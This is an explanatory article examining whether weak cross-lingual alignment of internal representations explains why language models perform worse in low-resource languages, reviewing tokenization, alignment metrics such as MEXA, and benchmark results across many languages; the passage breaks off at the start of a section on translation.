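# Does weak cross-lingual alignment explain why language models perform worse in low-resource languages?

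## What cross-lingual alignment is and how it could explain the gap

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict how text continues. Most current models are multilingual, which means they use a single set of learned numbers for English, Swahili, Korean and dozens of other languages. But the same question tends to get a worse answer in Swahili or Yoruba than in English. Meyer and Buys note in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) that researchers mostly attribute this gap to a shortage of training text.

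A shortage of text is a fact about training, though, and it leaves open what goes wrong inside the model when someone types a question in Swahili. One popular proposal is weak cross-lingual alignment. On this view the model represents a Swahili sentence too differently from the English sentence with the same meaning, so whatever it learned in English stays out of reach. ("Alignment" in this sense has nothing to do with making AI systems follow human values; the field uses one word for both.)

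### How a model reads a sentence

"The heart pumps blood" is "Moyo husukuma damu" in Swahili. If we remove the last word of each sentence, the model's task is to supply *blood* in English and *damu* in Swahili.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 entries. Developers build the list by counting strings in a sample of text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. Most common English words are single tokens, but the Swahili verb *husukuma* may not be. It combines *hu-*, which marks a habitual action, with *sukuma*, "push", and a tokenizer might split it between those two parts or at meaningless points, as in *hus-uk-uma*. Morphological complexity is the amount of grammatical information that a language puts into its word forms, and it is high in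 Swahili verbs.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured an average of 1.22 tokens per English word and 1.87 per Swahili word with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. Swahili often needs fewer words for the same content, so its disadvantage per sentence can be smaller than its disadvantage per word. At those averages, the four English words above come to about 4.9 tokens and the three Swahili words to about 5.6.

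The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an attention component at each layer brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward component does further processing at each position, and both add their results to the list. The updated list at a given layer is called the hidden state, or representation. By the middle of the stack, the state at *husukuma* represents more than the verb itself and can include the information that a heart is doing the pumping. After the last layer, the model uses the final state to score every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, *blood* or *damu* gets the highest probability.

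Researchers can also apply this last step to an earlier state, such as the one at layer 15, to see which word would come out. They call this the logit lens.

### Shared representation and partial alignment

This design doesn't force a model to treat *moyo* and *heart* alike. They are different tokens with different starting numbers, and a model could in principle store what it learns in each language separately, learning anatomy again for each one. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with another possibility, in which early layers map text from any language into a common space, middle layers compute in that space, and late layers turn the result back into words. The shared representation is the part of the space that several languages use for the same meanings.

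Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which Claude then expressed in the language of the question.

With this arrangement, a model could use what it learned from English when it processes Swahili. Researchers call such reuse across languages cross-lingual transfer. Suppose the training text included a hundred thousand English passages on how the heart works and forty Swahili ones. If "Moyo husukuma" reaches roughly the same middle-layer state as "The heart pumps", then everything the later layers have learned to do with the English state also applies to the Swahili one. The model can learn about circulation from the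 English passages, and needs the Swahili text only to learn how to convert Swahili into these states and the states back into Swahili. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) describes alignment as the assumption behind transfer: a model that has learned a task on English representations should manage the task in another language if that language's representations match.

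Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which a model represents the same meaning similarly in different languages. To measure it, researchers run sentences and their translations, called parallel sentences, through the model, compare the hidden states, and combine the comparisons into an alignment score. In a common test, called retrieval, a Swahili sentence passes if its hidden state is closer to that of its English translation than to that of any other English sentence in the set. The score is the share of sentences that pass.

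Papers use the term "weak alignment" in different senses. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) follows Hämmerl and colleagues in using it for this test, as opposed to a "strong" version in which the translation must also lie closer than any other *Swahili* sentence. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses it for the requirement that similarity should rise with closeness of meaning. "Retrieval criterion" is a better name for the test, and it leaves "weak alignment" free to mean a low degree of alignment.

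In a partly aligned language, some sentences would probably be aligned better than others. The sentence about the heart uses everyday words, so its state might be very close to that of its English translation. "Kongosho hutengeneza insulini" ("The pancreas makes insulin") contains a rarer noun, and its state might fall in a general region for body parts, about as close to English sentences about the liver as to the correct translation. The model would then store the fact about insulin but have no way to retrieve it from the Swahili sentence. Alternatively, the right state might form so late that few layers remain to use it.

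Perfect alignment may be impossible, and it isn't obviously desirable. Languages divide up concepts differently (Swahili *mkono* covers both hand and arm). They also differ in structural features such as word order, which researchers call typological distance, and in the amount and subject matter of their available text. Hämmerl and colleagues list such obstacles and add that removing every difference between languages could destroy information the model needs. For example, a model answering in Swahili needs information about which language to use.

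### Which languages are low-resource

If alignment depends on exposure during training, it may be weak in languages the model has seen little of. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. But *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which analyzed 150 papers that mention the term, found limited consensus on what qualifies.

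The usual scheme comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues' *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They sorted nearly 2,500 languages by the number of Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for raw text, and by the number of labelled datasets in two research catalogues. Labelled datasets contain examples that people have marked with the right answer.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
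|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Swahili, Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

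The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available in it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. At the time, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, more than 360 times as many as Somali, which had 5,500.

The classes are also coarse. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, point out that class 1 contains both Gujarati, which has 56 million first-language speakers and is supported by Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which has 1 million and is not. When they also counted the datasets on Hugging Face, 87 languages changed class, including Azerbaijani, which moved from class 1 to class 4.

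Language models learn mostly from raw text, so the number of labelled datasets is also somewhat less relevant to them. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for adjusting the classes by the amount of text a language has in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Meyer and Buys do something similar by counting characters in MADLAD-400, a training corpus that draws on the same archive. English has more than 200 billion characters there, Swahili has between 500 million and 5 billion, and Wolof and Luganda each have under 100 million. This puts Swahili in their middle tier. These counts are still a proxy, because the developers of the models they studied don't disclose the training mix.

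### Three causal accounts

Suppose now that a model aligns Swahili poorly with English and also makes many mistakes in Swahili. At least three causal stories fit.

The mediator account runs in a single chain:

*little Swahili text → weak alignment → wrong answers*

Weak alignment could be a mediator, meaning a step through which scarce training data lowers performance. With too little Swahili text, for example, a model would never learn to map Swahili well into the representation it shares across languages, and would make mistakes as a result. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models*, assert that unbalanced training text leads to misalignment among languages, and that under-representation of low-resource languages leads to poor performance in them. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, make the link from misalignment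 to mistakes testable on a single question that a model gets right in English and wrong in another language. They ask whether the model would have answered correctly in that language if it had reached the hidden state it reaches in English.

In the confounder account the arrows fork:

*weak alignment ← little Swahili text → wrong answers*

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. Here, the confounder could be that the model has not learned enough Swahili, which lowers its alignment score and also produces mistakes in other ways. For example, the model may never have seen facts that only Swahili speakers write about. Meyer and Buys start from the hypothesis that scarce text leaves a language's hidden states crowded into a small part of the available space. That would be a defect in how the model represents the language itself, distinct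 from the language's distance to English. If something like this causes the mistakes, raising the alignment score would do little or nothing to fix them. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) lists task difficulty, mismatched subject matter and model capacity as confounders alongside text volume.

The separate-faults account leaves alignment out of the chain:

*poor tokenization, or poor output in Swahili → wrong answers, whatever the alignment*

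In this explanation, a particular component of the model fails. The tokenizer might split the question into too many pieces, or the middle layers might compute the right answer and the late layers fail to express it in Swahili. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys several candidates, including tokenization, the way computers encode different scripts, and competition between languages for a fixed number of parameters. Some of these faults also stem from scarce data. For example, a tokenizer will be bad at Swahili if its developers built it from mostly English text, but the remedy is still to fix the tokenizer.

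These accounts can overlap. Poor tokenization could hurt performance by weakening alignment, if a word like *husukuma* is split into fragments and the model never forms the right middle-layer state for it. That would still be the mediator account, but with tokenization as the first cause. Different mistakes by the same model may also have different explanations.

### What each account predicts

Two idealised experiments would help to separate the effect of weak alignment from the effect of scarce training text. In one, a researcher improves the alignment of Swahili without changing the amount of Swahili text. In the other, the researcher trains a model on as much Swahili as English.

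| Account | Better alignment, same data | Equal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Errors fall | Alignment improves, and errors fall as a result |
| Confounder | Alignment improves, errors stay | Alignment improves and errors fall, by separate routes |
| Separate faults | Alignment improves, errors stay | Errors fall only where more text also mends the fault |

Training on equal amounts of data in each language cannot show whether alignment mediates the effect of data on accuracy or data quantity is a confounder that raises both. In either case, alignment and accuracy should rise together as Swahili text is added. The experiment is more useful for testing whether data quantity explains the whole gap. If Swahili still lags after equal training, the tokenizer or typological distance may be responsible. However, Shani and colleagues stress that equal numbers of bytes or tokens contain different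 amounts of content across languages, because an English letter takes one byte in the standard encoding, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three.

Improving alignment without adding data is the more informative experiment, but it is harder to do cleanly. Training on parallel sentences can improve alignment, but those sentences are also extra Swahili text. Continued pretraining, which further trains a finished base model on text in a chosen language, deliberately adds data and may also change alignment. Activation patching requires no training. The researcher runs the English question, copies the hidden state at some layer into the run on the Swahili question, and checks whether the output changes. However, the copied state may already contain the answer as well as the meaning of the question. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore also copy states from unrelated English questions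 with the same answer letter, for comparison.

A failure to reduce errors would also be ambiguous. The confounder and separate-faults accounts both predict it, but a defender of the mediator account could reply that the researcher had improved the wrong aspect of alignment. Hämmerl and colleagues observe that a classifier can use only part of a hidden state, so overall similarity might rise while the part that matters for the task stays the same.

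Comparing different kinds of questions is another way to test this explanation. If weak alignment causes the gap, better alignment should help most with questions that the model already answers correctly in English, such as the one about insulin, and should barely help with a question about a local inheritance custom that no English text in the training data described.

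## How large the performance gap is on benchmarks

The size of the performance gap depends on the model, the language and the type of question. In late 2026 the strongest models answer multiple-choice exam questions almost as well in Swahili as in English. But a small model given evidence in Tigrinya scores little better than chance, and so did leading models from early 2026 on questions in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria.

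### Knowledge questions

The most widely used test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of exam questions in English on subjects from law to medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Global-MMLU extends the test to 42 languages. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives the scores of current Claude models in 15 languages, as a percentage of the same model's score in English. An earlier version of the page has similar figures for older models. In the table, Haiku is the small, cheap model, Sonnet is mid-sized, and Fable is the strongest.

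| Language | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.6% | 89.3% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.4% | 85.9% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 94.0% | 83.9% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 87.0% | 64.9% | 93.6% | 98.5% |

The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2024, most of all in the languages where it was widest. Haiku 3.5 was barely usable in Yoruba, where it reached 46.1% of its English score. If it scored 80% in English, that would be 37% in Yoruba, not far above guessing. Much of the improvement is recent. Opus 4, from 2025, reached only 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba, while Opus 5.5 reaches 96.3%.

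The comparison is rough, because the older figures come from a different translation of MMLU and the newer models had the maximum time to reason. I doubt these differences explain a jump from 46% to 87%, but someone using a chatbot on its default settings may see a larger gap than the table shows.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English on a translated test of about 500 questions, but 58.5% in Hausa, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. Progress since then has not been steady. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better than its predecessor o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in Spanish, French and German.

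Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score also makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. If a model scores 95% in English and 98.5% of that in Yoruba, its Yoruba score is 93.6%. Its errors rise from 5 to 6.4 per hundred questions, an increase of more than a quarter. If a smaller model scores 90% in English and 87% of that in Yoruba, its errors more than double, from 10 to 21.7 per hundred.

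Averages across languages can also hide a low score in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU, whose 42 languages include Igbo and Chichewa. If the model scored only 60% in one of them, the average would fall by less than a point. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, an independent test on a shorter version of Global-MMLU in 16 languages, also finds small gaps on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 95 in English and 93 across all the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 95 and 92.

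### Everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers many more languages, with questions about everyday objects and activities. More than 350 researchers built it in two parts. In one part, native speakers corrected translations of the same 103 questions into 131 language varieties. In the other, speakers of 136 varieties wrote or checked 100 questions in their own language, many of them about local food and customs.

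The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the 2026 results was Gemma 4 31B. It averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in Sub-Saharan African languages. It scored 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones.

When closed models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were included, the best score on the translated questions was below 90% in only six languages, though in a few of those it was far below. The table gives the best score by any model in six languages.

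| Language | Translated questions (guessing: 25%) | Locally written questions (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |

The best model's score of 33% in Ekpeye has a standard error of nearly 5 points, because the test has only about 100 questions, so the model may have been doing little more than guessing. The same models answer these questions well in English. This gap fits the mediator and confounder accounts equally well, since a model that has seen almost no Ekpeye could be weak in every respect, including alignment.

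By contrast, the best model understands Lingala well enough to score 92% on the translated questions, but it gets only 72% on the local ones, where random guessing would get 50%. *Global PIQA* attributes drops like this to weaker cultural knowledge, which better alignment with English would not supply. However, the opposite pattern in Isoko suggests that the local questions vary in difficulty between languages.

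### Reading evidence

A reading task gives the model the relevant facts, so gaps in its knowledge should matter less. In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim, a picture and a passage of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They machine-translated the claims and passages into eight other languages and tested all 81 combinations of claim language and evidence language, using the same pictures throughout.

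Their main model was Qwen3-VL 4B, which is small enough for a fact-checking organization to run on its own equipment. With claims in English, its accuracy depended heavily on the language of the evidence:

| Evidence language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 55.00% |
| Spanish | 53.64% |
| Japanese | 51.84% |
| Javanese | 47.71% |
| Welsh | 43.24% |
| Māori | 38.70% |
| Tigrinya | 36.98% |

Guessing among three answers yields about 33% accuracy, so even in English the model was only 22 points better than guessing. It kept about two thirds of that advantage with Javanese evidence, less than half with Welsh, a quarter with Māori and a sixth with Tigrinya. Accuracy fell slightly less when the claim, rather than the evidence, was in a low-resource language. With a Tigrinya claim and English evidence, it was 40.09%. Two other small models showed the same pattern, though the size of the drop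 varied.

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the model fails to map these languages into the space it shares between text and images. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because poor tokenization or a poor translation would also make a long Tigrinya passage hard to read. They used Google's translation service, had a language model judge the quality of the translations, and describe the dataset as a diagnostic tool that humans have not verified. The results also don't carry over to large models, which they describe as more robust across languages.

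### Free writing in Kazakh and Mongolian

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model can write a good answer. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Thirty questions covered general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and twenty covered Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness using a reference sheet.

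| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 | 92.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 75.3% |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 15.7% | 4.7% |
| All eight | 90.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% |

Beibitkhan's main result is a gap of 13.8 points for Kazakh and 16.7 for Mongolian. But about half of each gap comes from one model, Aya Expanse, which often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz and produced garbled Mongolian. Without it, the gaps are 6.3 and 8.0 points.

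Beibitkhan also describes a "fluency illusion", in which answers read naturally but contain more mistakes. The averages for all eight models support this only weakly, since fluency in Kazakh fell by 11.0 points, almost as much as accuracy, which fell by 13.0. But Aya Expanse pulled the fluency average down, because its answers in the wrong language scored zero. The published averages imply that the other seven models scored at least 95% for fluency in Kazakh and 98% in Mongolian. Their accuracy and completeness fell by an average of 7 to 9 points in Kazakh and 11 or 12 in Mongolian. These models write both languages well but still give worse answers, which is hard to explain as a fault in the output alone.

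Beibitkhan also told the models to translate each question into English, answer in English and translate the answer back. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while the five models in the top row lost about one point. Beibitkhan suggests that those five already rely on English representations internally. With 50 questions, differences this small could easily be noise. The study also had a single author, and the model that graded the answers may be less reliable in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English.

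The construction of *Global PIQA* also provides some evidence about models' writing. A group working on Tamil found questions drafted by language models "consistently inadequate", and an Azerbaijani group discarded all of theirs. Two other groups kept only 14.6% and 22.0% of such drafts. None of these groups had models draft questions in English, where the results might also have been poor.

### Translation and mathematics

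Developers publish less about these tasks. The multilingual section of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, for example, covers only Global-MMLU and a knowledge test for Indian languages.

*Global PIQA* indirectly measures how well models translate into low-resource languages, because Gemini models drafted the translations and native speakers corrected them. The speakers changed 12.9% of the characters on average, or about 25 per question. They changed 132 per question in Urhobo, 209 in Idoma and 274 in Ekpeye, which is probably close to a full rewrite. These are also three of the four languages with the lowest scores on the translated questions. The models read and write these languages badly, as one would expect if they had learned very little of them.

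In the opposite direction, speakers checked Gemini's English translations of the locally written questions and changed 48.7% of them. This counts small corrections as well as serious ones, so it can't be compared with the share of characters. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) used text generated by Claude to train a Yoruba–English translation system that matched or beat Google Translate. Good translation between English and a language like Yoruba therefore dates back to at least 2024, but Ekpeye is a much harder case.

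*IrokoBench* (2024) contains math problems translated by humans into 17 African languages, along with knowledge questions and tests of logical inference. The math problems would be a useful check on current models because they rely less than exam questions do on facts that a model may have seen only in English.

### Gaps in well-resourced languages

Spanish is in the top class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and Claude models' Spanish scores on Global-MMLU are 98% to 99.8% of their English scores. But de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found a large gap between the two languages when they asked six chatbots how to vote in the United States. They wrote their report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each chatbot 15 questions for each of ten states in both languages, with web search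 switched on, and compared the answers with official sources.

Raters judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. In Spanish, the share fell by 7 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by more than 20 each for Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. About 64% of the overall decline came from answers that were basically correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The share of outdated or false answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

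De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the chatbots leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The chatbots refuted the claims 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish.

A general failure to understand Spanish is unlikely to explain this pattern. According to ISD, one of the researchers suggested a shortage of Spanish sources, but the report found that the chatbots cited similar types of sources in both languages. Another possibility is that chatbots search less when the user writes in Spanish. On the questions with false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English. On the voting questions, fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without a citation were complete.

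The size of the gap is uncertain because De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once and chose states with complicated or recently changed rules. But other tests also found more errors in other languages than in English. Fortune (2024) reported that in an earlier election test, more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots on news topics in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots made a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. These results might reflect what people publish about the news in those languages more than how well the models process them.

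### What the tests can mislead about

Translation can make a benchmark question invalid. *Global PIQA* had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use the same verb for both. It also had to drop two questions about directions because Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east and west. Native speakers caught these problems, but a test that relies on unchecked machine translation would count the resulting wrong answers as the model's mistakes and exaggerate the gap.

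A test's content can distort the result in the other direction. MMLU includes questions on American history and law, which remain in the Yoruba version. The model probably learned most of the answers from English text, so a translated test is a good measure of cross-lingual transfer but a worse measure of how well the model serves Yoruba speakers, who will also ask about things that English text rarely covers. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) tried to reduce this problem by having native speakers select MMLU questions relevant to Latvian and Giriama, a language of Kenya. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English and 88.8% in Latvian.

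The strongest models also score nearly as well in most tested languages as they do in English. Fable 5.2 scores between 99.2% and 99.8% of its English result in 13 of the 14 other languages that Anthropic lists. Anthropic excludes questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked. These make up as much as 1.7% of the total for a given score, which is more than most of the differences between languages. Because the scores barely vary, they are nearly useless for testing whether models give worse answers in poorly aligned languages. Smaller models and harder tests are more informative.

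Benchmarks also leave out most languages. *Global-MMLU* covers 42 languages and *Global PIQA* covers 141 language varieties, while Joshi and colleagues' lowest class alone contains 2,191 languages. Swahili often represents Africa in multilingual tests, but *IrokoBench* warns that results in Swahili are weak evidence of performance in the continent's more than 2,000 other languages, most of which have far less text. Giriama had no benchmark results before *LAG-MMLU*. Benchmarks usually include a language because researchers who speak it are available to write or check the questions, so the languages without scores are probably among those that models handle worst.

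## Correlations between alignment and performance across languages

Smaller models still answer much worse in some languages than in others, and they also align some languages with English much better than others. If weak alignment explains the worse answers, the poorly aligned languages should be the ones with the worse answers, and for the most part they are. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) compared alignment and accuracy in nine models and up to 116 languages and found an average correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

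The mediator and confounder accounts both predict a high correlation between alignment and performance. The size of the correlation therefore matters less than whether any of it remains after we account for the choice of score, a few extreme languages and the amount of training text.

### How researchers score alignment

A model computes one hidden state per token, so researchers first have to combine a sentence's states into a single list of numbers. Each state contains information only about its own token and the ones before it, so a plain average gives too much weight to the beginning of the sentence. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weight each state by its position. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Other researchers use only the last token's state.

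The usual way to compare two of these lists is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A language model's hidden states tend to point in nearly the same direction, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. For each language, Kargaran and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations, and between English sentences and unrelated sentences in that language. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1. A high cosine similarity for Swahili might therefore mean only that every Swahili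 sentence is close to every English one.

The retrieval criterion avoids this problem because it compares cosines only with each other. The MEXA score applies it in both directions: a pair passes if the two translations are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the other language. The score is the share of pairs that pass:

MEXA = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i]

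Here n is the number of pairs, cᵢⱼ is the cosine between Swahili sentence i and English sentence j, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows an example with three pairs and invented cosines.

| | The heart pumps blood | The pancreas makes insulin | The liver makes bile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyo husukuma damu | **0.91** | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kongosho hutengeneza insulini | 0.81 | **0.85** | 0.88 |
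| Ini hutengeneza nyongo | 0.79 | 0.83 | **0.87** |

The cosines of the true translations are in bold. The heart pair passes because 0.91 is the highest number in both its row and its column. The pancreas pair fails because the Swahili sentence is closer to the English sentence about the liver (0.88) than to its own translation (0.85). The liver pair also fails, because 0.87 is the highest number in its row but not in its column, where the Swahili sentence about the pancreas scores 0.88. It would pass if we searched only from Swahili to English. One pair in three passes, so the score is 0.33.

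The three translations have a high average cosine of 0.88, but the unrelated pairs average 0.82. If every number in the table were 0.4 lower, the translations' average would drop to 0.48, but the MEXA score would still be 0.33.

Three pairs are too few in practice, because in a table of random numbers each pair would have a 1 in 5 chance of passing. With n pairs, the chance is 1 in 2n − 1, so it falls to 1 in 199 for a hundred pairs. Kargaran and colleagues use about 100 pairs, which gives a 0.016% chance of scoring at least 0.05 at random. They compute the score at every layer and take the average or the maximum.

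The stricter version of the criterion also compares sentences within a language. A model that represents Swahili and English in two separate regions with the same internal layout could meet the ordinary criterion but fail the stricter one.

Another score, average neuron-wise correlation, compares hidden states position by position instead of sentence by sentence. For example, the values at the 700th position for a set of Swahili sentences are correlated with the values at the same position for their English translations. The score is the average of these correlations over all positions.

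### How closely accuracy follows alignment

Researchers first asked this question about multilingual BERT and similar older models, which represent text but don't write answers. Muller and colleagues proposed in 2021 that such models "first align, then predict", according to *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025). In *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023) then measured how alignment relates to transfer across languages. They trained four models in English on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and measured transfer as the proportional change from the English score, so a fall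 from 80 to 60 counts as −0.25.

The rank correlations between alignment and transfer ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 and were higher under the stricter alignment criterion in most cases. In the last layer before training, they were 0.82 to 0.86 under the stricter criterion and 0.51 to 0.69 under the ordinary one.

Kargaran and colleagues extended the work to models that generate text, including Llama 3.1 70B and eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed alignment from translations of the Bible and from FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences from Wikimedia sites. The table gives the average correlation between alignment and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

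| Test | Languages | Alignment from FLORES-200 | Alignment from the Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 116 (Bible: 101) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| m-ARC (science questions) | 31 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| m-MMLU (exam questions) | 33 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Comparisons between models fit the same pattern. Gemma 1 and Mistral 0.3 scored 85% and 84% on Belebele in English, but Gemma had a higher average alignment score (0.38 against 0.26) and averaged 56% in the other languages, against Mistral's 45%. Alignment is of little use, however, if a model has learned little in English. Llama 2 had better alignment than OLMo 1.7 but scored only 48% in English, against OLMo's 77%, and did slightly worse in the other languages. Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply the alignment score by the English score when they predict accuracy.

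In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the two-way retrieval test but replaced the hidden state with a record of which feed-forward neurons were active. Across nine models and the same three tests, their score, NeuronXA, had an average correlation with performance of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for MEXA. The improvement varied widely between models. On Belebele, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.94 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement also nearly disappeared when they averaged over tokens without weighting them. MEXA was then slightly ahead on two of the three tests, so how researchers combine the tokens seems to matter as much as which score they use.

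Huang and colleagues also correlated NeuronXA with two measures of transfer. The correlation was 0.93 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 0.77 for a test of factual knowledge in 53 languages. They suspect the second correlation is lower because the factual test, with about 3,000 items, is too small. Of their tests, the factual one is closest to the insulin example, in which a model learns a fact in English and has to use it in Swahili.

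These studies measure alignment with English. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead searched for translations in all 1,190 directions between 35 languages, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The search worked best in the middle layers, but even there it succeeded less than half the time on average. For low-resource languages, the success rate was less than half that average. They then trained both models in five high-resource languages to pick out details such as times and places from spoken-style commands, and tested them in 25 other languages. Languages that were better aligned before training tended to score higher after it. The correlation was significant at p < 0.01 in both models, which with 25 languages requires a coefficient of at least about 0.5.

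Alignment also varies widely between language pairs. Wilie and colleagues examined 31 languages in four models and found that neuron-wise correlations were strong between high-resource languages but weaker when a pair included a low-resource language. Languages from the same family or region were also better aligned. In the middle layer of one model, Aya Expanse, representations of English and Russian sentences overlapped with those of Indonesian sentences, and Chinese with French, while some other languages did not overlap.

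Huang and colleagues give similar examples from Llama 3.1 8B. The share of sentence pairs that passed their test was 0.84 for Italian and French and 0.18 for Italian and Uighur. It was 0.53 for Kazakh and Tatar, two Turkic languages, even though the researchers classify both as low-resource. A language's alignment with English may therefore understate how well it aligns with related languages.

Wilie and colleagues attribute the weak alignment to sparse data, typological distance and morphological complexity, but they didn't test these causes separately. They also point out that most of their high-resource languages are Indo-European, so some of the strong alignment among them may come from the languages being related.

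### Translation and in-context learning

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) also studied translation. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B in 44 languages.

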